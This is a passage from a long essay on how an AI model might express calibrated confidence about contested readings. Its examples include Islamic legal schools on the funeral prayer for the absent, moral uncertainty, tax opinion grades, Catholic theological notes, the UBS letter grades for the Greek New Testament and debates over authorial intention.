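Correctness is the hardest to test. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that researchers can't directly measure overconfidence about fundamental moral claims by counting how often people are right. They suggest an indirect sign. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and converts to egalitarianism a year later, the 99% was probably too high. They also expect people to be overconfident in ethics because people are overconfident almost everywhere else. In the research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. The same suspicion seems fair for religion and law, although it doesn't show which school's members are overconfident.

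### How an average can look like ignorance

Suppose a model knows the funeral literature well. It is 95% sure that the Hanafi and Maliki schools say the prayer is not prescribed, and 95% sure that the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools say it is. If a developer wants one number for "Islamic law prescribes it" and gives the schools equal weight, the result is

$$P(\text{prescribed})=\frac{0.05+0.05+0.95+0.95}{4}=0.50$$

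A model that was trained on no Islamic law, and so assigns 0.50 to each school, also averages 0.50. A user who saw only the average could not tell the two models apart.

The four separate values distinguish the well-read model from the ignorant one, and anyone can score them against each school's recorded positions. If the well-read model has all four positions right, its Brier score is 0.0025, while the ignorant model's is 0.25. The average of 0.50 can't be scored this way, because no book records a position for "Islamic law" averaged across the schools.

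It is also possible to calculate how much of the doubt comes from disagreement. Pick one of the $n$ schools at random and ask whether it prescribes the prayer. Write $p_s$ for the model's probability that school $s$ does, and $\bar p$ for the average. The variance of the yes-or-no answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is, splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)}_{\text{doubt about what each school holds}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_s (p_s-\bar p)^2}_{\text{difference between schools}}$$

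The total is 0.25 for both models. For the well-read model, 0.0475 comes from doubt about what the schools hold and 0.2025, or 81%, from disagreement between them. For the ignorant model, all of it comes from doubt about what the schools hold. More study would substantially help only the ignorant model.

If four numbers are too many, a range from 0.05 to 0.95 still preserves most of the contrast with the ignorant model, whose range would run from 0.5 to 0.5. But the range doesn't show which schools are at which end, and it would be the same if three schools prescribed the prayer and one didn't. Readers may also think it means the model knows almost nothing. Unlike Field's range for the roller skates, it doesn't express a belief that the law may have no answer.

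Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, also complain that a single probability can't separate ignorance from conflict. They want models to report truth, falsity and indeterminacy as three numbers that needn't add up to 1. Four older GPT models rated five statements this way. A statement that lying to save a life is both right and wrong averaged 0.605 for truth and 0.470 for falsity. A statement that the number of stars is even got 0.865 for indeterminacy.

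This is weak evidence. There was only one statement of each type, and the one about lying stated the conflict outright. The paper also emphasizes that the three numbers added up to more than 1 in 66% of ratings, which it compares with a chance rate of half. But five-sixths of all possible triples of numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1, so random numbers would have done so more often than the models' ratings did. The complaint about single probabilities is still right, but ordinary probabilities can represent conflict between schools if each is given for a named school.

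### Where could the weights come from?

Developers who still want one number can give each school a weight $w_s$, with the weights adding up to 1, and compute $\sum_s w_s p_s$. Even with equal weights, the result depends on which schools someone chose to list. The Ja'fari school, which most Shia Muslims follow, also requires the body to be present. Adding it as a fifth school with $p_s = 0.05$ lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.41, even though no jurist has changed position.

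Weighting the schools by adherents measures how the population is divided among them. If two-thirds of the people counted belonged to the Hanafi and Maliki schools, the average would be 0.35. That is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group belongs to a school that prescribes the prayer, which could be useful in sociology. It would be a bizarre probability about God's law, because a baby boom in Indonesia, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, would raise it. It is also a poor agreement estimate (a prediction of what share of a specified group would accept a reading), since many people don't know or don't share their school's position.

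Counting scholars has the advantage that they have studied the evidence, but their judgements may not be independent. If a thousand Shafi'i jurists learned a ruling from the same manuals, their number reflects the size of the Shafi'i colleges more than the strength of the argument. Someone also has to decide who qualifies as a scholar, and the schools may not agree on that.

The asker's own membership is the most useful source of weights. Suppose the model thinks there is an 80% chance that the user is Shafi'i and a 20% chance that the user is Hanafi. Then

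$$0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.05=0.77$$

This 77% is the chance that the user's own school prescribes the prayer. The model can remove most of the doubt by asking which school the user follows. Once it knows, the figure becomes 95% or 5%.

The remaining possibility is to weight each school by how likely it is to be right. This addresses what many believers want to know, but a model that did it would be taking sides in the dispute. These likelihoods also can't serve directly as weights, because more than one school can be right. The Hanafi and Maliki schools agree about this prayer, so if one is right, both are. A person who is 50-50 on the question should give each of the four schools a 50% chance of being right about it, and those chances add up to 200%. Proper weights would require something like the probability that each school's whole method is the correct one, and even then, jurists can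 reach a wrong ruling by a correct method. The exercise would make no sense to al-Ghazali, who thought both sides could be right.

### The parallel with moral uncertainty

Philosophers have a well-developed theory of what to do with several rival authorities. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem that Catholic theologians were already debating in the sixteenth century. They give each theory a credence, meaning a degree of belief, and where the theories can be compared they recommend the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness",

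$$EC(A)=\sum_i c_i\,CW_i(A)$$

where $c_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $CW_i(A)$ is how strongly that theory favours option $A$. It is the weighted average again, with theories in place of schools.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues show that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, so she follows utilitarianism. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she gives each 30%. The rival is now the most likely theory, so she switches to it, even though both versions of utilitarianism give the same advice in her case. A chatbot that always answered from the largest school would have the same problem. South Asian Hanafis divide into Deobandis and Barelvis, among others, and counting them separately could make another school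 the largest, even on questions where all Hanafis agree.

Defenders of the rule have proposed counting two theories as one only if they will never lead to different advice. By that standard, almost every jurist would count as a separate school.

The parallel with moral uncertainty is limited because the answers serve different purposes. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two of her three options are fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, which seems sensible because she has to act and that option avoids the worst mistakes. But nobody should report that a text means something every school rejects. Interpreters don't have to choose a compromise, since they can describe each reading and say who holds it.

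The user may still have to act. A Muslim whose aunt died abroad this morning will either pray for her or not, and the theory is more helpful with that choice. One objection is that the theories it compares share no common scale. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and there seems to be no fact about which theory makes the choice matter more. Some theories don't even have a scale of their own. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but doesn't specify how much worse.

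It is hard to find a useful exchange rate between moral theories, because the rate can depend on the case used to set it. Prioritarians, for example, give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose they value a life at the square root of its length, while utilitarians just count the years, and a drug gives each patient nine more years. Both theories agree that saving two patients of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so we could try using the value of saving one patient as the common unit. For a 16-year-old, the utilitarian gain is $25-16=9$ and the prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth nearly 17 utilitarian ones.

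To compare theories fairly, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli replied that the choice of best and worst is arbitrary, and that we owe fairness to people, not theories. MacAskill and colleagues accept much of this, but they think giving theories "equal say" is reasonable when there is no fact about how the theories compare. They would do this by equalising how widely each theory's scores spread around their average.

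The objection doesn't affect the probabilities that each school holds a claim, because they are already on one scale. It does affect any attempt to average how much the prayer matters to each school. A Shafi'i may regard it as a good deed that would be a pity to miss, and a Maliki may regard it as an act of worship with no basis in the law, but there is no common unit in which to subtract one value from the other. The claim must also mean the same thing for every school. If "prescribed" means at least recommended, the Hanbali figure might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, because on SeekersGuidance's account that school only permits the prayer. The equal-weight average would then fall from 0.50 to 0.275.

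AI researchers already use both approaches in ethics. *Accounting for Context* (2026) assigns credences to ethical theories and can use them to score actions by a weighted mean. It notes that because the credences must add up to 1, lowering one theory's credence may raise another's, even if nothing new supports the other theory. *MET* (2026) gives a model a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty. The model can weigh the theories by credibility and choose the most probable answer, or compare what several frameworks conclude "without reducing them to a single metric". For questions about what a text means, comparison is the better default because users can add weights later, but they can't recover the separate positions from an average.

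### When a school disagrees with itself

All this assumes that the school has a view. McBride concedes that finding out what rabbinical law requires may take difficult interpretation, sometimes including moral judgement. If so, we can't always establish what a school holds just by looking it up.

Members of the same school can disagree. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist of Hanbali training who died in 1328, accepted the prayer for the absent only if nobody had prayed over the person where they died. The Hanbali position in FiqhQA has no such condition. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether a ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers. Justice Gorsuch, for the majority, and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh, in dissent, all argued from the meaning of the statute's words but reached opposite answers. Anyone who had been 95% sure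 of "the textualist answer" would have had trouble saying afterwards whether they were right.

Schools also change their positions. The Catechism of the Catholic Church allowed the death penalty in rare cases until 2018 and has called it inadmissible since. A claim about Catholic teaching on the subject therefore needs a date.

Atif and colleagues handle the problem by taking their rulings from one authority, the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference work that sets out the schools' positions side by side. They prompt models to mention any disagreement within a school, and they give partly correct answers a middle grade. This makes the test workable, but it measures whether a model agrees with the encyclopedia about the schools, so a model could lose marks for describing a real minority view.

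Lewis faced a version of the same problem in fiction. One Holmes story puts Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder and another puts it in his leg, yet he had only one wound. Lewis had first suggested splitting an inconsistent story like this into consistent parts and counting as true only what is true in all of them. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), he preferred to count whatever is true in at least one part. On this view, it is true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places.

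Both methods can be applied to a divided school. Suppose the question is whether Hanbalis may pray for an absent person who has already had a funeral. The position in FiqhQA is that they may, but Ibn Taymiyya disagrees. If one recognised jurist is enough to make a view Hanbali, a model with complete information about the literature should assign nearly 100% to both "a Hanbali view allows it" and "a Hanbali view forbids it". If all Hanbalis must agree, it should assign nearly zero to both "the school allows it" and "the school forbids it". A 50% answer would wrongly suggest that the model lacks information about who holds which view.

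A model can name a narrower authority than a school of thought, such as a particular manual, a court in a given year or Ibn Taymiyya himself. Narrower claims are easier to check, but most people ask broader questions, such as what Islam teaches or what the law means.

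## How have lawyers and religious scholars graded their own certainty?

American tax lawyers, Muslim jurists, Catholic theologians and the editors of the Greek New Testament all use fixed grades to show how firm a reading is. A model could use these grades instead of percentages, but their meaning depends on the system. A grade may describe the chance of winning a case, the strength of the evidence or how far a teaching binds believers.

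### Tax opinions

A taxpayer who wants to claim a doubtful deduction can pay a lawyer or accountant for a written opinion on whether it would survive a challenge from the Internal Revenue Service. The adviser usually states the conclusion as one of a few standard grades. In *Tax opinion confidence levels*, Smith lists six, from "not frivolous" up to "should", and notes that all except "should" match a safe harbour, a level of support that protects someone from a penalty. Some advisers add "will" at the top.

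The grades matter because penalties depend on them. According to The Tax Adviser, a tax return preparer generally needs "substantial authority" for a position, or only a "reasonable basis" if the return discloses it. A tax shelter position must meet the "more likely than not" standard whether or not the return discloses it.

The middle column below gives the percentages in *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, a guide from the tax law firm Wood LLP. The right-hand column gives the provisions of the US Treasury's regulations.

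| Grade | Practitioner's figure | Treasury regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Will | "Nearly assured" | No figure |
| Should | About 60% | No figure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | No figure, but between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not" |
| Realistic possibility of success | Not listed | About one in three, in rules since replaced |
| Reasonable basis | 20% or 25% | No figure, but well above "not frivolous" |
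| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% | No figure |

Only the 50% line has official backing today. The other figures are convention, and practitioners disagree about them. Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* puts "reasonable basis" at roughly one in three, the figure the Treasury once assigned to a higher grade. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at about 10% to 20%.

The Treasury defines "substantial authority" by the weight of the statutes, rulings and cases on each side, and it accepts that both sides of a question can have it. That fits the conventional 40% figure, because two opposed positions can't both be more likely than not, but each can have a 40% chance if the remaining 20% goes to some compromise result.

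All of these percentages assume that the IRS challenges the claim and a court decides it on the merits. Wood LLP stresses that the adviser must assume an audit, although audits are rare. Suppose the IRS has a 2% chance of challenging a deduction, and the taxpayer would then have a 40% chance of winning. The taxpayer's overall chance of losing the deduction is only $0.02\times0.6=1.2\%$, but the opinion must be based on the 40% chance of winning.

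Nobody seems to have published a study that sorts tax opinions by grade and compares them with results in court. Such a study would be hard to do because opinions are usually confidential, many disputes settle, and the cases that reach court are a biased sample. Suppose half of the positions graded "should" have an 80% chance of winning and half have a 40% chance, so that a 60% estimate is right on average. If the IRS litigates only the weaker half, taxpayers will win 40% of the cases and their lawyers will look overconfident.

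Individual defeats are easy to find. In 2004 a federal court in Connecticut disallowed about $106 million in losses claimed by a partnership linked to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and upheld penalties despite legal advice at the "should" level. But a single defeat is weak evidence against a 60% grade. "More likely than not" is even harder to test because it only sets a minimum probability. An adviser who reserved it for positions with a 95% chance would be using it correctly, so only a win rate clearly below half would be evidence of misuse.

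The grades may run high because the taxpayer pays for the opinion and, according to Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*, clients want it to be as strong as possible. The adviser has to please the client without breaking the profession's standards.

### Certain and probable evidence in Islamic law

Muslim jurists classify evidence as either definitive (*qat'i*) or probable (*zanni*). They apply this distinction first to whether a text really comes from God or the Prophet, and then to whether it can have more than one meaning.

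Jurists treat the Qur'an's transmission as certain. They give a report about the Prophet the same status only if so many people passed it on at every stage that they could not have agreed on a lie, and most reports don't meet that standard. Jurists grade certainty about meaning separately. Qur'an 4:11 gives a daughter who is the only child half of the estate, and "half" has only one meaning. Qur'an 2:228 tells divorced women to wait three *quru'* before they remarry, but the word can mean menstrual periods or the times of purity between them. Hanafis choose the first meaning and Shafi'is the second, although neither school doubts that the verse is authentic. The dispute about the funeral prayer for the absent is also about meaning rather than authenticity.

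Doubt about whether a report is authentic compounds with doubt about what it means. If a report is 90% likely to be authentic and, supposing it is, 70% likely to mean what a jurist thinks, then the chance that it supports the ruling is $0.9\times0.7=63\%$. Jurists didn't do this arithmetic, but they defined probable belief in a way that resembles the tax lawyers' 50% line. In a short primer on legal theory, al-Ghazali's teacher al-Juwayni, who died in 1085, defined *zann* as accepting two possibilities when one is more apparent than the other, and *shakk* as accepting two possibilities when neither has the advantage.

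In *The Economy of Certainty*, Zysow sees Islamic legal thought as divided mainly over whether a rule of God's law can rest on mere probability. Some theories required certainty in every detail of the law, including that of the Zahiris, a school that kept to the apparent meaning of texts. The theories that accepted probability were historically dominant and include those of the leading schools that survive today.

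Wagih (2017), in *Certainty and probability, from theology to the 'servant' sciences*, reports that Muslim theological schools disagreed about which knowledge was certain, and so even defined certainty and probability differently. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a theologian who died in 1210, argued that the words of a text don't give certainty without supporting evidence from outside the text. A model that calls a ruling "definitive" therefore needs to specify whose theory of certainty it is using.

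Even the *musawwiba* allowed only one correct answer where a text is definitive, so a jurist who calls his proof definitive also denies that his opponents may reasonably disagree. Nobody can check these claims against God's own ruling, but if two schools claim definitive proof for contradictory rulings, at least one of them is overconfident.

### Al-Nawawi's code

Most rulings in Islamic law rest on probable evidence, so jurists also needed a way to rank the opinions within a school. The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi devised the best-known ranking system for his thirteenth-century manual *Minhaj al-Talibin*, which became a standard text of his school.

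In *Cosmopolis of law*, Kooriadathodi (2016) quotes the preface in which al-Nawawi explains his terms. These terms show which view he prefers, whose views he is choosing between, and whether the dispute is strong.

| | Choosing between al-Shafi'i's own opinions | Choosing between his followers' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute is strong | *azhar*, "the more manifest" | *asahh*, "the more valid" |
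| The dispute is not strong | *mashhur*, "the well-known" | *sahih*, "the valid" |

In this code, "the more valid" indicates a more serious dispute than "the valid", because the comparative implies that the other side also has some validity. An English reader would naturally take "the more valid" to be the higher grade, and a model that translated the words without learning the code would make the same mistake.

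Al-Nawawi applies this system to rules about ritual washing under uncertainty. If a man has pure water and impure water and can't tell which is which, he should look for evidence and use the water he thinks is pure. A blind man may do the same. Al-Nawawi marks this last ruling *azhar*, so al-Shafi'i must also have expressed a contrary opinion with a good case behind it. If the choice is between water and urine, the man should not investigate. He should mix the two and purify himself with dust instead. Al-Nawawi marks that ruling *sahih*, which means that some follower of al-Shafi'i disagreed but had a weak case.

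Calder observes in *Islamic Jurisprudence in the Classical Era* that al-Nawawi stated his school's doctrine without trying to separate it from the disputes behind it. That is unusual in a short manual. The reader gets one ruling to follow and a hint of how hard it was to choose.

The grades measure an opinion's standing within the Shafi'i school, not whether the school is right. A jurist may not issue a fatwa based on the view rejected in favor of an *azhar* ruling, but individuals may follow that view in their own practice. Nergis (2025) reports this rule in *Nevevî’nin el-Minhâc’ında ‘Sahih’ Olarak Nitelediği Bazı Görüşlerin Müteahhir Fukahâca ‘Zayıf’ Olarak Değerlendirilmesi*, a Turkish study that comes closer than any other source here to checking a religious scholar's grades.

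Nergis found sixteen rulings that al-Nawawi stated without any sign of weakness but that later Shafi'i jurists judged weak. In one, al-Nawawi says that someone who purifies himself with dust must keep his intention in mind from the moment he carries the dust to his face until he wipes part of his face. He marked this *sahih*, which should mean that the opposing view is weak. Yet al-Ramli and al-Shirbini, two leading commentators of the sixteenth century, adopted the opposing view. Two other leading jurists, al-Ansari and Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, agreed with al-Nawawi.

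In other cases al-Nawawi disagreed with himself. The *Minhaj* allows up to twelve units of the optional mid-morning prayer, but in two other books he gives a maximum of eight. Nergis traces the twelve to a weak report and the eight to a sound one.

Sixteen is very few compared with the 70,000 legal problems that traditional scholars count in the book, according to Kooriadathodi. But sixteen divided by 70,000 is not al-Nawawi's error rate. Many of his rulings carry no grade because nobody disputed them, and the later jurists had learned the law largely from his book, so their agreement with him isn't independent. They also disagreed among themselves about the sixteen. A better test would be whether later jurists overturned *azhar* and *asahh* rulings more often than *mashhur* and *sahih* ones. The *mashhur* sample would be small, though, since SeekersGuidance counts only 23 uses of that term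 in the book.

Counting books doesn't reveal the Shafi'i school's position either. IslamQA quotes a classical warning that ten authors may agree on a ruling that is still "strange" by the school's standards and contrary to the majority. A language model that learned Shafi'i law from the books most often copied online could mistake such a ruling for the school's position.

### Catholic theological notes

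Catholic theologians built a longer scale for grading doctrines. *Theological Notes and Censures* (Schrader, 2025) defines a theological note as a brief description of how a proposition relates to divine revelation, often including how certain it currently is in theology. The magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, can assign notes that bind the faithful. Theologians also assign notes, but only as their own opinion about where a question stands.

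In his widely used textbook *Fundamentals of Catholic Dogma*, the German theologian Ludwig Ott (died 1985) gave each thesis a note that graded its certainty. These are his main grades, with an example of each.

| Note | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *De fide* (of faith) | God revealed it and the Church teaches it as revealed | Mary was taken up body and soul into heaven |
| *Fides ecclesiastica* (ecclesiastical faith) | The Church teaches it definitively, but not as revealed | A particular pope was lawfully elected |
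| *Sententia fidei proxima* (close to faith) | Theologians generally think God revealed it, but the Church hasn't finally said so | Mary committed no personal sin in her life |
| *Sententia certa* (certain) | The Church hasn't finally ruled, but it follows from revealed doctrine | God tested the angels who fell |
| *Sententia communis* (common) | Theologians generally accept it, but it remains open to debate | God also tested the angels who stayed good |
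| *Sententia probabilis* (probable) | It has reasonable arguments in its favour | Since Mary entered heaven, nobody has received grace without her intercession |

All the examples come from Ott except the papal election, which comes from a Vatican commentary that Schrader quotes. The two rows about angels show how fine the distinctions can be. Schrader explains that scripture describes angels who turned against God, which directly implies that they had a choice. A theologian who concludes that the good angels also had a choice must add the premise that God created all the angels in a similar state. That premise is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion less direct, so Ott grades the conclusion lower.

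These grades only partly form a scale of confidence. Ott regarded teachings of ecclesiastical faith as just as infallibly certain as dogmas, so the first two grades differ in the source of their certainty, not the amount. At the lower end, Schrader points out that contradictory opinions can both be "probable" at once, because there may be good arguments on each side. "Probable" therefore can't mean a likelihood of, say, 60%, since the two opinions would add up to 120%. The comparative is also misleading here, as it is in al-Nawawi's code. A "more common" opinion has less support than a "common" one, because "common" implies that nearly all the theological schools agree.

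The Assumption, the doctrine in the first row, shows how a grade can change without much change in anyone's confidence. Catholics had believed it for centuries. Before 1950, some theologians graded it "close to faith" because they thought God had revealed it, while others graded it "theologically certain" or "common" because they thought its revelation could not be established. Pope Pius XII then defined it as a dogma. A theologian who had always been sure it was true still had to change its grade, because the grade also records what the Church has taught and what Catholics must believe.

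Negative notes, called censures, are even further from probabilities. "Heresy" implies that a statement is false, but theologians can censure a technically correct statement as "offensive to pious ears". Schrader cites an example from the Jesuit theologian Sisto Cartechini, a prayer with the words "St. Peter, perjurer and apostate, pray for us". Peter did deny Jesus under oath in the Gospels, so the objection is to the prayer's irreverence. Cartechini also listed the effect of denying each kind of teaching, with denial of a dogma being a mortal sin against faith. The Church sometimes restricted censures. During a long quarrel about grace and free will, the pope forbade each side to call the other's system heretical.

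Nobody appears to have tested the notes systematically. "Close to faith" sounds like a forecast that the Church could one day define the doctrine, but popes have defined only two new Marian dogmas since 1850, too few to test it. Historians could look for teachings whose grades later fell. For centuries theologians commonly taught that unbaptised infants go to limbo, a state of natural happiness without the vision of God. In 2007 the Vatican's International Theological Commission called limbo a possible opinion and gave reasons to hope that such infants are saved. The teaching had clearly lost support, though calling it "common" did not mean it was permanent.

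The detailed notes and the textbooks that used them largely disappeared from seminaries after the Second Vatican Council ended in 1965. The magisterium now distinguishes three levels of teaching: dogmas that Catholics must believe, doctrines that they must hold, and other teachings that call for "religious submission of will and intellect". *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) still uses the older notes, mapping the three tiers of a Protestant-designed test for language models onto them.

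### The letters in the Greek New Testament

The original manuscripts of the New Testament are lost, and the surviving copies differ. Some copies of Mark's Gospel, for example, lack the words "Son of God" in the first verse. The United Bible Societies (UBS), an association that supports Bible translation, publish a Greek edition for translators in which a committee of scholars chooses between the variants and grades its certainty about each choice from A to D. Unlike the other religious grades, these concern a historical fact, since what the original text said doesn't depend on what a reader believes it means.

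The committee changed its definitions in the fourth edition, published in 1993.

| Letter | First three editions | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | The text is virtually certain | The text is certain |
| B | There is some degree of doubt | The text is almost certain |
| C | There is a considerable degree of doubt | The committee had difficulty in deciding |
| D | There is a very high degree of doubt | The committee had great difficulty in deciding |

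Kent Clarke's *Textual Optimism* (1997) compared editions of the United Bible Societies' Greek New Testament and found that many of the letter grades had risen. The fourth edition had more As and Bs than the earlier ones, fewer Cs, and few Ds. The committee said it had reconsidered all 1,437 sets of variants. Clarke called the change "grade inflation" and argued that the fourth edition implied far more certainty than the earlier ones had.

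In a 2002 review of an essay by Clarke and Kevin Bales, William Petersen, another scholar of the text, objected that the comparison was meaningless because the definitions had changed. He accused the pair of failing to check. Clarke replied that the essay had set out both sets of definitions in detail, and that the change made the rise more surprising. If an A used to mean "virtually certain" and now means "certain", a variant needs more support to keep its A, yet many variants moved up a letter.

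Clarke is clearly right about the carelessness. His larger argument is good but not conclusive, because it assumes that the committee's words mark distinct levels of certainty. Someone who is 90% sure of a reading could describe it as "almost certain" or as subject to "some degree of doubt", so the new definition of B may not be much stricter than the old one. Even a real rise in confidence doesn't prove overconfidence, because the earlier committee may have been too cautious.

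Ward, in *After a while a C feels like a B*, quotes a teacher who suspected that the rise in letter grades reflected "the comfort we all gain with new ideas over time". This would explain the higher grades without new manuscripts, but it would do little to justify them. Editors who have printed a reading for twenty years may feel surer of it simply because they are used to seeing it.

The fifth edition (2014) kept the four letter grades and adopted more than thirty changes to the wording of the Catholic Letters, the short books from James to Jude. As a modest check on the grades, anyone can look up whether the abandoned readings had low grades in 1993. The Nestle-Aland edition, which prints the same text for scholars, has begun to mark places in these letters where the editors found two readings equally good. This is more informative than a C, because the reader learns which alternative is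 just as likely.

### Turning the grades into numbers

A tax grade converts into a probability fairly easily because it refers to an event. The taxpayer either wins or loses, and the chances of the two results add up to 100%. The adviser's percentage may be badly calibrated, but it is clear what evidence would show that. Lawyers could use the same grades for the park ordinance, for example by giving a "should" opinion that a court would let an ambulance in. That probability would not depend on whether Hart or Dworkin is right about what judges do in hard cases.

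The letter grades for the Greek text could also become probabilities, because they concern a fact, but the committee never assigned percentages to them. Anyone who turned a B into 85% would be inventing the figure, and there is no steady supply of answers to check that figure against. A newly discovered papyrus might support one reading, but even a very early copy isn't the author's original.

*Zann* means that one possibility is stronger than the other, so a figure above 50% is a fair translation, though the word doesn't specify how far above. Al-Nawawi's terms can't be translated even that precisely. *Sahih* indicates that the rejected opinion is weak, but a model can't infer from it a 95% chance that God agrees with the ruling or that every later Shafi'i will. The model could forecast whether al-Ramli accepted the ruling and check that forecast against his commentary, but the forecast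 would be its own, not al-Nawawi's.

Converting grades to percentages distorts the Catholic notes most. God's testing of the fallen angels is graded "certain". If "close to faith" became 95% and "certain" became 90%, readers would suppose that the Church thinks this teaching has a one in ten chance of being false. A model can, however, properly put a percentage on its own memory of the grade. It might be 98% sure that Ott marked the testing of the good angels as *sententia communis*, and a reader with the book could check.

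## When is an artist's intention a fact?

The question "What does the green light mean?" can be about what F. Scott Fitzgerald had in mind while writing *The Great Gatsby* or about what the novel means. What he had in mind is a fact about his life, and letters, drafts and interviews are evidence about it, so an answer that a model gives with 80% confidence can be right or wrong. Readers who agree on every fact about Fitzgerald can still disagree about what the novel means, because they disagree about whether his intentions matter. A model should therefore work out which question it is answering before it assigns a confidence level.

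### Asking the author

In 1963 Bruce McAllister, a sixteen-year-old in San Diego, was tired of hunting for symbols in English class. He mailed four questions to 150 well-known writers, including whether they planted symbols on purpose. According to The Paris Review's *Document* (2011), 75 replied. Sixty-five of the replies survive; McAllister lost the other ten to "a kleptomaniacal friend".

The sample is heavily skewed toward science fiction writers. McAllister (2011), in *Bruce McAllister presents 75 authors talking about symbolism in their writing*, recalls that science fiction writers were 30% of the people he wrote to and that all of them answered. That makes 45 of the 75 replies, so only 30 of the other 105 writers responded. A count of yeses and noes would mostly reflect the views of science fiction writers, so the individual answers are more useful than any total.

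Mental Floss' *Famous Novelists on Symbolism in Their Work* prints a dozen replies to the question of whether novelists consciously use symbolism. Jack Kerouac answered "No", John Updike answered yes, and Ray Bradbury wrote that he never consciously put symbolism in his work. Authors are usually the best witnesses to their own conscious plans. If a critic claimed that Bradbury planned the symbols in his work, his reply would be strong evidence against it, and a model could reasonably be 90% confident that Bradbury was right.

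An author's testimony is much weaker evidence about what he did without noticing. Isaac Asimov denied planting symbols consciously, then asked how anyone could avoid doing it unconsciously. Norman Mailer thought the best symbols are those a writer notices only after finishing the book. An author interviewed after publication may therefore confuse what he planned with what he saw later as a reader. Ralph Ellison described writers who notice a symbol partway through a story and then start to use it deliberately, so what they intended depends on the draft.

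McAllister explained symbolism in the survey with an example in which the four main characters of *The Scarlet Letter* stand for Nature, Religion, Science and so on. Ayn Rand refused to accept this as a definition. Some of the writers who answered no may only have been denying that they wrote allegories of that kind.

Authors also change their accounts. In a 1950s radio interview, Bradbury said he had written *Fahrenheit 451* when he was worried about book burning. In old age he insisted that the novel was not about censorship. A model given only one of these statements will be overconfident about what he meant.

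Joseph Heller's answer is the hardest to reconcile with the view that authors have the last word. He wrote that readers often found symbolism he had not intended, that they always had good reason to, and that they had seen much that was in the book without his knowing it. If he was right, an author can settle what he intended without settling what the book means.

### The case against intention

McAllister told The Paris Review that the writers answered because nobody had asked them before. The New Criticism, then the leading approach in American classrooms, studied the text without considering the writer. *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946) made its most famous argument, that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Wimsatt later clarified that this applied to a work's meaning as well as its quality.

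Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument about availability is a dilemma. If the poet did what he set out to do, the poem shows it and nobody needs to ask him. If he failed, a critic has to look outside the poem, and any evidence found there is of something that never got into it. They add that a poem belongs to the public because it is made of language, which is public.

In "The Intentional Fallacy", Wimsatt and Beardsley prefer public evidence, such as grammar, dictionaries and the literature that dictionaries draw on, to private evidence, such as letters, journals and conversations about how the poem came to be written. They treat the special meanings that a poet or his circle gave to particular words as an intermediate kind of evidence. They admit that this kind can be hard to distinguish from private evidence, and that a poet's biography can sometimes show what his words meant.

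Wimsatt and Beardsley's best example is a stanza by John Donne. It contrasts the "moving of th' earth", which brings harm and fear, with a greater but harmless trembling of the heavenly spheres. One scholar took the moving earth to mean Copernicus's earth, which travels round the sun, and could show that Donne knew the new astronomy well. Wimsatt and Beardsley think the line is about an earthquake. The earth's orbit is smooth, whereas an earthquake fits the floods of tears and tempests of sighs earlier in the poem. In Donne's lines, people also work out what the movement "did and meant", and the past tense suits an event that is over.

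On this theory, 85% confidence in the earthquake reading would measure how strongly the words favour it, given the English of Donne's time. A historian can check part of this by finding out whether people in the early 1600s used the phrase for earthquakes. The rest is a judgement about how well the reading fits the words, and Wimsatt and Beardsley accept that close reading sometimes reaches no certain conclusion.

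Wimsatt and Beardsley do not deny that intentions are facts. T.S. Eliot's Prufrock has heard mermaids singing, and a song by Donne has a similar line, so a critic may wonder whether Eliot was alluding to it. Eliot was alive when they wrote in 1946, and anyone could have written to ask him. They grant that his reply might be clear and, "within its limit, irrefutable", but they compare asking him to settling a bet and think his reply would have nothing to do with the poem.

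### Hirsch and the probable reading

E.D. Hirsch gave the best-known defence of authorial intention in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that a claim to have read a text correctly needs a standard, and that the only convincing one is what the author meant. He held that this meaning never changes, but that the work's significance, his term for how it relates to a reader's concerns, does. A critic who connects the green light in *The Great Gatsby* with today's house prices is describing its significance.

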